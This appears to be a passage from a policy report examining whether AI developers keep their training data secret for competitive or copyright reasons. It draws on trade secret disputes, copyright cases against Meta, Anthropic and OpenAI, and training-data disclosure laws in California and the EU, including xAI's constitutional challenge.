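Employees who change jobs take what they know with them, and California, where many leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. The former employer can sue over trade secrets, as xAI did against OpenAI. Law360 reports that the judge who dismissed the suit did not let xAI revise its complaint a second time. The ruling concerned what xAI had alleged, so it does not establish that no secrets reached OpenAI. It does suggest a weakness in relying on the courts. Secrecy is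 attractive because rivals cannot easily see inside a developer's training process, but this also makes theft hard to prove.

Competitors can also learn about a recipe through data vendors, because companies that hire outside firms to write or rate example answers have to tell those firms what they want. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a large supplier of such work, had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI, some of them marked confidential, in online files that anyone with the link could open. Even a careful vendor learns which kinds of data its customers will pay for, and it can use that general experience when it works for their competitors.

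A rival can also get some of the benefit without learning the recipe. In distillation, it sends many questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. In 2023, for example, researchers at Stanford spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They used these to turn a small Llama model into an assistant, called Alpaca, that behaved much like the OpenAI model on simple requests.

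Distillation copies behaviour that a model shows in its answers, including behaviour that came from expensive post-training data. It does not reveal which pages a filter removed before pretraining or what share of the corpus was code. Developers try to prevent distillation by setting contract terms, limiting use, and hiding some of the model's intermediate reasoning. Keeping the corpus secret does little to stop it, because the rival learns from the model's answers.

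### When the technology changes

A secret can also lose its value without leaking. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) describes a dispute between two self-driving truck companies. CreateAI accused Bot Auto, founded by CreateAI's former chief executive, of taking its methods for labelling road data. CreateAI had relied on several convolutional neural networks, an older design for recognising images, for different tasks. Workers had to mark objects and hazards in images collected over thousands of miles of driving, so a good labelling system was expensive to build.

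Bot Auto used a single transformer, the type of network used in chatbots. According to the evidence, it could learn more from unlabelled data and needed far less human labelling. Both companies sorted some things into "red" and "green" classes, but in September 2026 a Texas appeals court found that this did not show that Bot Auto had taken CreateAI's much more detailed system. The evidence also supported the conclusion that CreateAI's labelling rules were of little use to Bot Auto's design.

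The ruling is limited. CreateAI was appealing the denial of a temporary injunction, and the court also relied on problems with secrecy and a lack of irreparable harm. A key statement about incompatibility came from a witness who had moved from CreateAI to Bot Auto. As Brown notes, the court did not hold that outdated technology ends a trade secret.

Text filters may stay valuable longer than those labels did, since developers have used similar filters through several generations of language models. But a threshold that suits one model size or set of sources may not suit the next. If so, a developer could publish the recipe for an old model at a lower commercial cost than the recipe for its current one. Researchers could still learn a lot from the old recipe, especially if they could also study the old model.

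### Which parts of the recipe are worth most

The value of a disclosure depends on what the reader could do with it. The evidence supports only a rough ranking.

| Part of the recipe | What a rival could save | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Filter rules and thresholds | Trials, plus training compute if the filter beats its own | Settings need adjusting in a different pipeline |
| Mixture weights | Trials of many combinations | The best proportions depend on the rival's own sources |
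| Synthetic-data methods | The work of finding instructions that produce useful text | The rival must still pay to generate and check the text |
| Practice tasks for post-training | The labour of writing tasks and automatic graders | A task teaches little once the model can solve it reliably |
| A list of broad sources | Very little | Rivals already use the web, books, code and research papers |

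The first two rows follow from experiments such as those in *FLUX* and Olmo 3. The next two are based more on the labour involved. In a practice task, a model might have to repair a faulty program, and a grader would run the program and reward a correct repair. A rival that obtained thousands of these tasks could start training on them immediately, but one that learned a mixture weight would still have to gather the text.

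The upper rows of the table omit much of what safety researchers want to know. A competitor could not save training compute by learning that a filter removed 0.2% of documents as weapons-related and missed one hazardous page in twenty. The filter's exact rules and the documents it removed are more sensitive, partly for security reasons, but a developer has little commercial reason to withhold the error rate.

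Outsiders would need to train on a company's corpus to measure its advantage over public data, but the company will not release the corpus because it says the advantage is valuable. Buccafusco et al. (2025) describe this as an "information paradox" in trade secret law generally, because it is hard to judge whether a secret deserves protection without first revealing it. A court or regulator can reduce the problem by examining the secret in confidence, but the public still has to trust that examination.

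A company may also be free to disclose its data recipe even if doing so would help competitors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its stock market listing, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not require Anthropic to publish its data recipe, but it allows the directors to accept some commercial loss if they think a disclosure would make AI safer.

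The bottom row of the table is the hardest to explain on commercial grounds. xAI has argued in a lawsuit against California that even descriptions of its datasets are trade secrets, and a detailed list could help a rival by naming a specialised archive or seller it had overlooked. But a rival would gain almost nothing from learning that a company trained on a well-known collection of books, while writers whose books are in it could use that information to sue.

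## How much of the secrecy is about copyright?

A copyright owner who sues an AI developer must show that the developer copied a particular work. Most authors cannot see what is in a training corpus, so a developer that names its sources gives them evidence they would struggle to find on their own. US courts can normally award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 100,000 registered books, the total would be at least $75 million and could reach $15 billion. A company might therefore describe the books it trained on only as publicly available data.

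### From a table in a paper to a lawsuit

Meta's February 2023 paper on Llama 1 listed 85 gigabytes of books in its table of training sources. The paper said these came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of about 70,000 out-of-copyright books, and from "the Books3 section of ThePile". It did not describe Books3 any further.

Three writers worked out the rest from public documents. Kadrey, Silverman and Golden's *Complaint* (2023) against Meta cites EleutherAI's paper introducing the Pile. The paper explains that Books3 was a copy of Bibliotik, which the writers call a "shadow library", a site that offers copyrighted books for free without permission. The person who compiled Books3 had said publicly that it held 196,640 books. Anyone could download it, and the writers attached a list of their own books in it.

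Meta was sued for copyright infringement on 7 July 2023. Eleven days later it released Llama 2 without naming the model's data sources, as it had done for Llama 1. The lawsuit may not have caused the change, because Meta had probably written most of the Llama 2 paper by then. Meta also had a commercial reason to say less, since the company Together had just rebuilt the Llama 1 corpus from its published description.

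Evidence from the case suggests copyright was the more important reason. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed the same sources, including Books3, for both models in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Meta's rivals had already seen those names in the Llama 1 paper, although they could not have known how little had changed. Meta therefore hid little from them by leaving the names out the second time, but it avoided repeating that it had used Books3.

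Disclosing less about training data does not prevent lawsuits. Authors who sued OpenAI in 2023 knew only the name of its "Books2" dataset and what share of GPT-3's training data it made up. They estimated that it held about 294,000 titles and argued that only shadow libraries offered so many. The New York Times, which sued that December, relied partly on a list of web domains that OpenAI had published for GPT-2 four years earlier. The newspaper's site was among the largest sources on the list.

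### What became public in Kadrey v. Meta

Before a trial, each side must hand over relevant documents in a process called discovery. A protective order typically lets the other side's lawyers and experts read confidential material but bars them from publishing it. The public sees a document only if someone files it in court, and a judge can still seal parts of the filing to protect a trade secret.

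In January 2025 Meta asked Chhabria to seal large parts of several filings, including passages about LibGen, another shadow library. In his *Order re Meta's Sealing Requests* (2025) he called the request "preposterous" and found that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to keep useful information from competitors. He quoted a Meta employee's warning that media coverage of the company's use of a pirated dataset could weaken its negotiating position with regulators. That April, Chhabria (2025) refused several more redactions but let Meta hide the names of the entities involved.

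His January finding is unusually direct evidence that a developer claimed confidentiality for reasons other than competition. But it concerned only one set of filings, so it does not show that Meta's filters or data mixture lack commercial value.

The unsealed evidence shows that Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers often did not hold the necessary rights, and only one proposed a price. Meta had downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to test whether training on its books would help. In spring 2023, after employees took the question to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on them. It gave up on licensing once it confirmed that LibGen contained most of the works certain publishers could offer. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries.

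Meta had post-trained its models not to recite their training text. Experts for both sides tested whether this worked, and safety researchers can use their results. Meta's expert used prompts designed to draw out memorised passages and got no more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests on the model most prone to recitation. Researchers can learn much more from such a test when they know that the model trained on the text, as discovery had established here.

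The plaintiffs also asked for material much closer to safety research. They wanted the data described in parts of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers, including those on fine-tuning the models for safety. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) noted that this appeared to be "a staggering amount of data", and the plaintiffs narrowed their request. In an order of 13 January 2025, the court required Meta to provide two hours of testimony about its measures against unwanted outputs. It also ruled that a Meta witness should have answered a question about which prompts the company had trained its model not to engage with. The order entitled only the plaintiffs, not the public, to these answers.

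### What became public in Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how the company acquired its books. A co-founder downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million books from LibGen that June. In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it switched to buying millions of print books, many of them used, and paying contractors to cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

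Alsup also described how Anthropic chose among the books. Engineers looked at each book's language and subject and whether its author was famous, then trained models on different selections and compared the results. Anthropic came to value books with "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of", which most competitors could have guessed.

They would have learned more from the exact proportions. Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the composition of its data mixtures, then took it back in April 2025. *Bartz v. Anthropic parties fight over production of datasets spreadsheet* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these cases, reports that the authors also wanted a copy of the scanned books outside the controlled environment where they could inspect them. Anthropic replied that the dataset had cost it tens of millions of dollars and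 was "available to no other AI company in the world". Withholding information weakened Anthropic's legal position, because when Alsup considered its defence, he held gaps in the evidence against the company.

In January 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, ruled on Anthropic's redactions almost line by line. Her *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) is better evidence about motives than either side's arguments, because she could compare the hidden passages with the company's reasons for hiding them.

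| Material Anthropic wanted to redact | Ruling | Her main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of words used in training | Public | It matters to the case and is out of date |
| Sources of Claude 1's corpus and their shares | Mostly sealed | The breakdown has "obvious competitive import" |
| An employee's view that books are better than web text | Public | It is central to the case, and the harm is unclear |
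| Estimates of what text from different sources was worth | Figures sealed | They contain technical and business insight |
| Experiments on training with books | Graphs sealed, some text public | General statements are not commercially valuable |

For Claude 1, she unsealed each source's share of the unique tokens, but only two of the source names, "Books" and "Academic". In an internal document on deduplication, she rejected Anthropic's redactions in ten places and let it hide the remaining pages it had marked. She wrote that some redactions seemed to have no purpose except to obscure the strength of the authors' arguments. Anthropic had presented one passage as lessons from its own research, but the passage also shared tips from rivals, so she doubted the lessons were secret.

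Anthropic was therefore protecting both commercial information and its legal position, sometimes in the same document. Martínez-Olguín often cited a figure's age as a reason to release it, which supports the idea that developers could describe their older corpora with little commercial harm.

Her order unsealed a mathematical statement of how well models memorise text, which is useful to researchers who study memorisation. But she was weighing the public's interest in a copyright case, so she released information about books. None of the documents on her list appears to concern the removal of weapons knowledge or other hazardous text.

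### What OpenAI had to show

In January 2025, a federal judge in northern California ordered OpenAI to give plaintiffs a complete training dataset, according to the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). This is full access, the highest of the five levels of disclosure, but only for the plaintiffs.

In The New York Times v. OpenAI, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data on computers it controlled. The Times told the court in November 2024 that its team had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of the results. Little of what the team found has become public, and it was searching for news articles, so the results would probably have revealed nothing about safety filters. Later disputes were about what users had asked ChatGPT. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over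 20 million anonymised conversations, again only to the plaintiffs.

Some of the early data no longer exists. Chat GPT Is Eating the World notes that OpenAI destroyed Books1 and Books2, so nobody can examine them, even with the company's permission. Anthropic agreed in its settlement with the authors to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror once it no longer had to preserve them as evidence. The authors had good reason to ask for this, but destroying the files rules out any later study of them.

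### The law in late 2026

Fair use is a defence that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Judges Alsup and Chhabria applied it to AI training two days apart in June 2025. Alsup found that it was fair use to train Claude on the authors' books and to scan books Anthropic had bought, but that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. According to the court's *Order* (2026), the hearing on final approval of the settlement had not yet taken place in April 2026.

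Chhabria ruled for Meta too, but warned that training on copyrighted works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. The plaintiffs had offered no evidence of such harm to their own books. His ruling covers only thirteen authors. They also claim that Meta uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them, and AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that the court will take up that claim in early 2027. According to the wiki, more than 80 copyright suits against AI companies are pending. The academic publisher Cognella filed one of the newer suits, *Complaint* (2026), in May over the training of Llama.

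On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided Thomson Reuters v. Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross, a startup, built a search tool for legal research. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and passages from court opinions that varied in how well they answered it. They based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database.

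Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Opinion of the Court*, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a very similar purpose. The case also shows that a copyright owner can use training material to prove copying. The trial judge compared the memo questions with the headnotes and the underlying opinions, and found 2,243 headnotes that Ross had plainly copied.

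The court stressed that Ross's tool, unlike generative AI, retrieved existing passages and wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* nevertheless reports that lawyers expect plaintiffs and defendants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges did fair use a disservice and misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright when there are very few ways to express an idea. The ruling does not bind the California courts hearing the Meta and Anthropic cases, but a developer whose product competes with the works it was trained on now has more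 reason to avoid naming those works.

### Do developers have different data to hide?

In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), published by the European think tank Open Future, Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller doubt that the names of sources are a real commercial secret. They argue that all major developers pretrain their models on more or less the same corpus, "all of the (publicly available) data". If so, summaries listing each company's most-used websites would look nearly identical and would reveal no meaningful trade secret. Warso and Keller suggest that companies may be reluctant to make this similarity obvious, and may also be stalling until regulators can penalise them.

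The court records partly support Warso and Keller's argument that developers use similar training data. Meta and Anthropic both downloaded Books3 and LibGen, and Meta relied on Common Crawl, as many other developers do. But Warso and Keller infer the similarity without having seen the companies' lists, and their argument concerns broad sources. Two developers could start with the same pages and still differ greatly in what they discarded and how often they repeated the rest.

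Developers reply that their datasets do differ. Anthropic's scanned books are the best example, since a rival would have to spend a lot of money and time to assemble a similar collection. Anthropic (2025) argued that details of its datasets in a hearing transcript were "highly confidential and trade secret information". Martínez-Olguín's later rulings suggest that this fairly describes exact quantities, prices and proportions, but they offer much less support for hiding the data's general subjects or the fact that a company used books at all.

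Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, says in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic avoid describing their pretraining because of both competition and copyright risk. She doesn't say which matters more. Her view carries some weight because her group published the Pile, and the group's openness about Books3 allowed the writers to trace their books to Meta.

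Even confidential disclosure can create legal risk. Music publishers are suing Anthropic in a separate case, and in 2025 the court ordered the company to give them unredacted briefs from the authors' case. In *Def's Reply ISO Mot. for Clarification of PO* (2025), Anthropic asks the court whether the publishers may use confidential material to bring future claims against it. A company worried about this would be cautious about showing its corpus to anyone, even researchers who promised to keep it private.

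### What would tell the motives apart

If copyright were the main concern, developers would be more open about data they had paid for, and there is some evidence that they are. IBM, which scored highest on the 2025 transparency index, was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. OpenAI has announced agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp, although it does not name its data suppliers in its system cards.

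Anthropic's scanned books suggest that the secrecy is not only about copyright. The company bought the books, and Judge Alsup found that both scanning them and training on them were fair use, yet Anthropic closely guarded the details of the collection. It may have partly feared authors' claims, since it could not be sure of winning, but its commercial interest in secrecy is clearer.

The Allen Institute is harder to interpret. It published the Olmo 3 corpus even though that corpus comes largely from Common Crawl, which contains many copyrighted pages, so copyright risk evidently does not stop every developer from disclosing its data. But the institute is a nonprofit with less money for plaintiffs to pursue, and Chhabria noted that whether copying served a profit-making or an academic purpose could matter a great deal. The institute also has no product whose recipe it needs to protect, so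 both motives for secrecy are weaker there.

Another test is whether developers disclosed more after winning in court. OpenAI released GPT-5 about six weeks after the June 2025 rulings, and Google and Mistral released new models later that year. Open Future quotes the three companies' descriptions of their training data, each a few sentences long, and finds OpenAI's and Google's largely consistent with what they had published before. This is only weak evidence against the copyright explanation, because the legal risk remained high. Chhabria had warned that other authors might win, and Anthropic soon agreed to pay to settle claims over pirated books. A final Supreme Court decision in favour of developers would be a much better test. If they still refused to name their sources, copyright would be a poor explanation.

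For now, the kinds of details that a developer withholds are more informative. A rival and a copyright owner would want different things:

| Information | Value to a rival | Value to a copyright owner |
|---|---|---|
| Names of book collections | Low | High, because it identifies the works |
| Data mixture | High | Moderate, because it indicates how much the model relied on books |
| Quality-filter thresholds | High | Low |
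| Experiments on adding or removing books | High | High, because they indicate what the books were worth |
| Error rate of a weapons filter | Low | Low |

With Llama 3.1, Meta again described how it processed its training data but did not name the sources. It had decided to train on LibGen the year before. Naming the sources could have helped authors bring copyright claims. Since Meta was willing to publish processing details that could help competitors, copyright seems to have been the stronger motive for leaving the sources out. Companies with closed models withhold both kinds of information, so their motives cannot be separated in this way.

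Neither motive easily explains why developers do not publish the error rate of a weapons filter. A copyright owner might argue that a company able to find and remove texts about pathogens could also have removed pirated books, but the company already conceded that ability when it said it filters its data. The company might instead fear that a high error rate would embarrass it, or it might never have measured the rate.

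## Can the law make developers describe their data?

California and the European Union each require developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models, but neither requires them to release the data itself. Apart from lawsuits, these summaries are the main way the law can make information about a closed model's training data public. Companies object that a detailed summary would reveal trade secrets, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to stop California from enforcing its rule.

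### California's twelve topics

The California law is Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which the governor signed in September 2024 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have offered to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website, covering:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
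- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a general range
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether the data includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
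- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Someone studying a weapons filter would look first at what the developer wrote about cleaning its data. A developer that removed texts about pathogens has to say that it processed its data and why, but nothing on the list requires it to explain how the filter worked, how much text it removed or how much hazardous text got through.

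The statute does not say how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. Shen and colleagues trace the phrase to lobbying. An earlier version of the bill required "a description" of the data. Opponents objected that the bill was technically unrealistic, defined its terms poorly and did too little to protect trade secrets. Legislators then changed "a description" to "a high-level summary" and, after more lobbying, let developers give ranges for the number of data points.

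California's AB 2013 does not exempt trade secrets, as Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. It exempts only systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal bodies.

AB 2013 contains no penalties. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not issued guidance on what a summary should contain.

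Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations. Private parties can sue only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties. Shen and colleagues conclude that a writer whose book is in a corpus would do better to sue for copyright infringement. A developer might therefore face more legal risk from describing its data fully than from breaking AB 2013.

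### What the companies posted

OpenAI's summary lists the same broad sources as its GPT-5 system card, in nearly the same words. OpenAI published that card five months before AB 2013 took effect. The summary also mentions synthetic data. In it, OpenAI says that it began collecting data around 2018, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

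xAI's summary also names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. Shen and colleagues judge Anthropic's to be the most detailed of those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic tried to address every topic on the list and gave some information about how it acquired and processed its data. On processing, OpenAI says that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information.

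Google posted one short statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising and search to YouTube and Gemini. It says the datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". OpenAI also describes the data for its systems together. Neither summary therefore shows how the data differed from one model to the next, which safety researchers often need to know.

### xAI's case against the law

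xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It posted its own summary the next day as a precaution, and says that this summary reveals no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional claims.

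xAI first argues that California is taking its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. xAI says that its data sources, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods are all trade secrets, and that publishing them would destroy their secrecy.

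xAI gives legal data as an example. Most developers would think to collect opinions from court websites, but a developer that also used the legal site Justia or the Government Publishing Office might train a better model, and rivals could copy the idea from a list of sources. Both sources are well known, so using them is not a very convincing secret. xAI's other example, a private collection of briefs that a developer might assemble on common legal questions, is more convincing.

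xAI argues both that California is seizing its property outright and that, even if it is not, the regulation goes too far. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won the first kind of claim over trade secrets. For the second, courts weigh the economic harm, the character and purpose of the government's action, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected the law to protect the information when it invested. xAI began building models in early 2023, almost a year before legislators introduced the bill.

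The Monsanto decision also weakens part of xAI's claim. The Supreme Court found that a company had no reasonable expectation of secrecy for data it submitted when the law already allowed the government to disclose it. xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 after California had enacted AB 2013, so its claim is strongest for its oldest models, Grok-1 and Grok-2. Details of their data have probably lost much of their commercial value, unless xAI still uses the same datasets.

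xAI also relies on a 2002 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients. The law required manufacturers to list the additives in each brand, which would have made the brands much easier to copy. A published data mixture would be similar to such a list, but the summaries that developers have posted in California are far less specific. Hattingh makes the same distinction with a hypothetical new filtering method. A developer could disclose that it filters its data and still keep the method secret.

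xAI's second claim is that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI argues that the law dictates what companies say and is meant to expose biased data, which would put pressure on the views that appear in its models' output. It wants the courts to apply "strict scrutiny", under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

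It adds that consumers would learn more from tests of a model's performance than from facts about its datasets. That is probably true of most consumers, since few could make much use of a token count, but safety researchers need to know about the data as well.

Finally, xAI claims that AB 2013 is too vague. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it cannot tell whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". Its complaint about length is reasonable, given how much the posted summaries differ.

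### Why the judge refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal of the US District Court for the Central District of California refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he still accepted that xAI had the right to sue, because the company clearly wanted to disclose nothing further and the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it.

Bernal thought that information about datasets could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not identified one. The company conceded that many developers' datasets overlap. It did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI could have asked to file the details under seal, as Meta and Anthropic did in their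 copyright cases.

The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they give people information about a product they might use. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and to be no more extensive than necessary. He found it implausible that no consumer could use information about training data. He also rejected xAI's argument about bias, because the language xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill and is not in the statute.

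The evidence at that stage did not settle whether California was demanding more than it needed. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim, but to get an injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

He found the vagueness claim less persuasive. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint with no apparent difficulty, and a law can give fair warning without listing everything it covers.

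### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Its opening brief, filed in May, again asked for strict scrutiny and repeated the claims about vagueness and trade secrets. In March it had filed a brief in a Supreme Court case arguing that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny. The headings of that brief, xAI (2026), include the complaint that the Ninth Circuit's approach "has no limiting principle".

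California responded on 15 July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state said the summaries help people compare AI systems and judge where a system's biases or limitations might come from. It also argued that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had still not named a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

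Several groups filed briefs supporting California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed one with 28 scholars and civil society groups. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026) compares a training-data summary to an ingredient label. LASST wants the court to apply the test from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in Zauderer, which is more lenient than the one Bernal applied. Under the Zauderer test, a government can generally require a business to state purely factual, uncontroversial information about its product if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome.

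Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, also sided with the state. It argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

The brief most relevant to safety research came from a group of AI researchers, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that they warned that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination", another name for train-test overlap. Contamination is a real problem, but AB 2013 would do little to solve it, because none of the 12 topics covers whether the data contained test questions and a developer could address them all without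 checking.

At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his own court. The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so the constitutional claims could remain unresolved long after it rules.

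The court's reasoning may matter more than whether xAI wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad free-speech ruling, which could endanger other disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. A ruling that AB 2013 is vague or takes xAI's property would threaten those laws less. Supporters of AB 2013 who spoke to Transformer thought xAI would probably lose.

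Sokhansanj argues that xAI's trade secret argument looks weak if California accepts summaries like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, because xAI would then have to explain why its own summary needed to reveal more. But in defending the law, California told the court that AB 2013 requires only general descriptions, so it would find it hard to use the same law to demand details that would help researchers, such as a filter's error rate.

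### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The Act's preamble says the summary should take account of trade secrets and be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

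In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template that all developers must use, which makes European summaries easier to compare than Californian ones. The first part of the template covers the model and the size and types of its data. The second covers where the data came from, and the third covers how it was processed, including how the developer respects copyright holders' wishes and removes illegal content.

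The Commission protected trade secrets by varying how much detail developers must give. They must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies can list fewer. Developers who licensed data from copyright holders need only say so and state what types of data the licences cover. They report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

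A full list of domains would let safety researchers check, for instance, whether sites that host virology papers were among a model's largest sources. The section on illegal content is less useful for this research, because material such as a lecturer's notes on how a virus spreads is normally legal. A developer could therefore describe its measures against child abuse images and terrorist propaganda and leave out its filter for weapons knowledge.

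Large developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries that followed the template (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026).

Blankvoort and colleagues graded five published summaries, mostly from open-source projects. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, supported the research, so the standard for passing may be demanding. The study shows that small teams can fill in the template, but leading companies have more secrets to protect than open-source projects do, so filling it in might still harm them commercially.

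Like Warso and Keller, Blankvoort and colleagues suspected that companies were exploiting a gap in enforcement. The Commission could not penalise anyone for ignoring the rule until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also require a developer to hand over information.

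Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, published since then, describes the content of its web data about as generally as the Californian summaries do. The AI Office will have to decide how vague an answer it will accept in the template's free-text parts.

### Safety laws with an exemption for trade secrets

California's SB 53, from 2025, and New York's RAISE Act are aimed more directly at dangerous AI. They require developers of the most advanced models to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Unlike AB 2013, both laws let developers withhold trade secrets.

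| | AB 2013 | EU summary | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Training data | Training data | Management of catastrophic risks |
| Trade secrets | No exemption, but only a high-level summary | Less detail for sensitive sources | Developer may withhold them |
| Enforcement | Probably California's attorney general | European Commission | State attorneys general |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation under SB 53 |

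Under SB 53, a developer can black out trade secrets in the documents it publishes, and the state must leave them out of its own public reports. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve". They make a lawsuit like xAI's less likely to succeed, but they may weaken the transparency the laws are supposed to provide.

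Suppose a developer relies on data filtering to keep its model from learning about weapons. It might mention the filter in its SB 53 documents but redact the filter's error rate as a trade secret. The rate would be little use to a rival, so the claim might well fail in court. But the developer first decides what to redact, and a researcher who can't see the redacted text has little basis for challenging that decision.

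Hattingh thinks these laws would survive a constitutional challenge more easily than AB 2013, partly because of the exemption and partly because the public has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths. He also suggests developers could show some information to regulators without publishing it. That would help the public only if the regulators had the skill to assess it.
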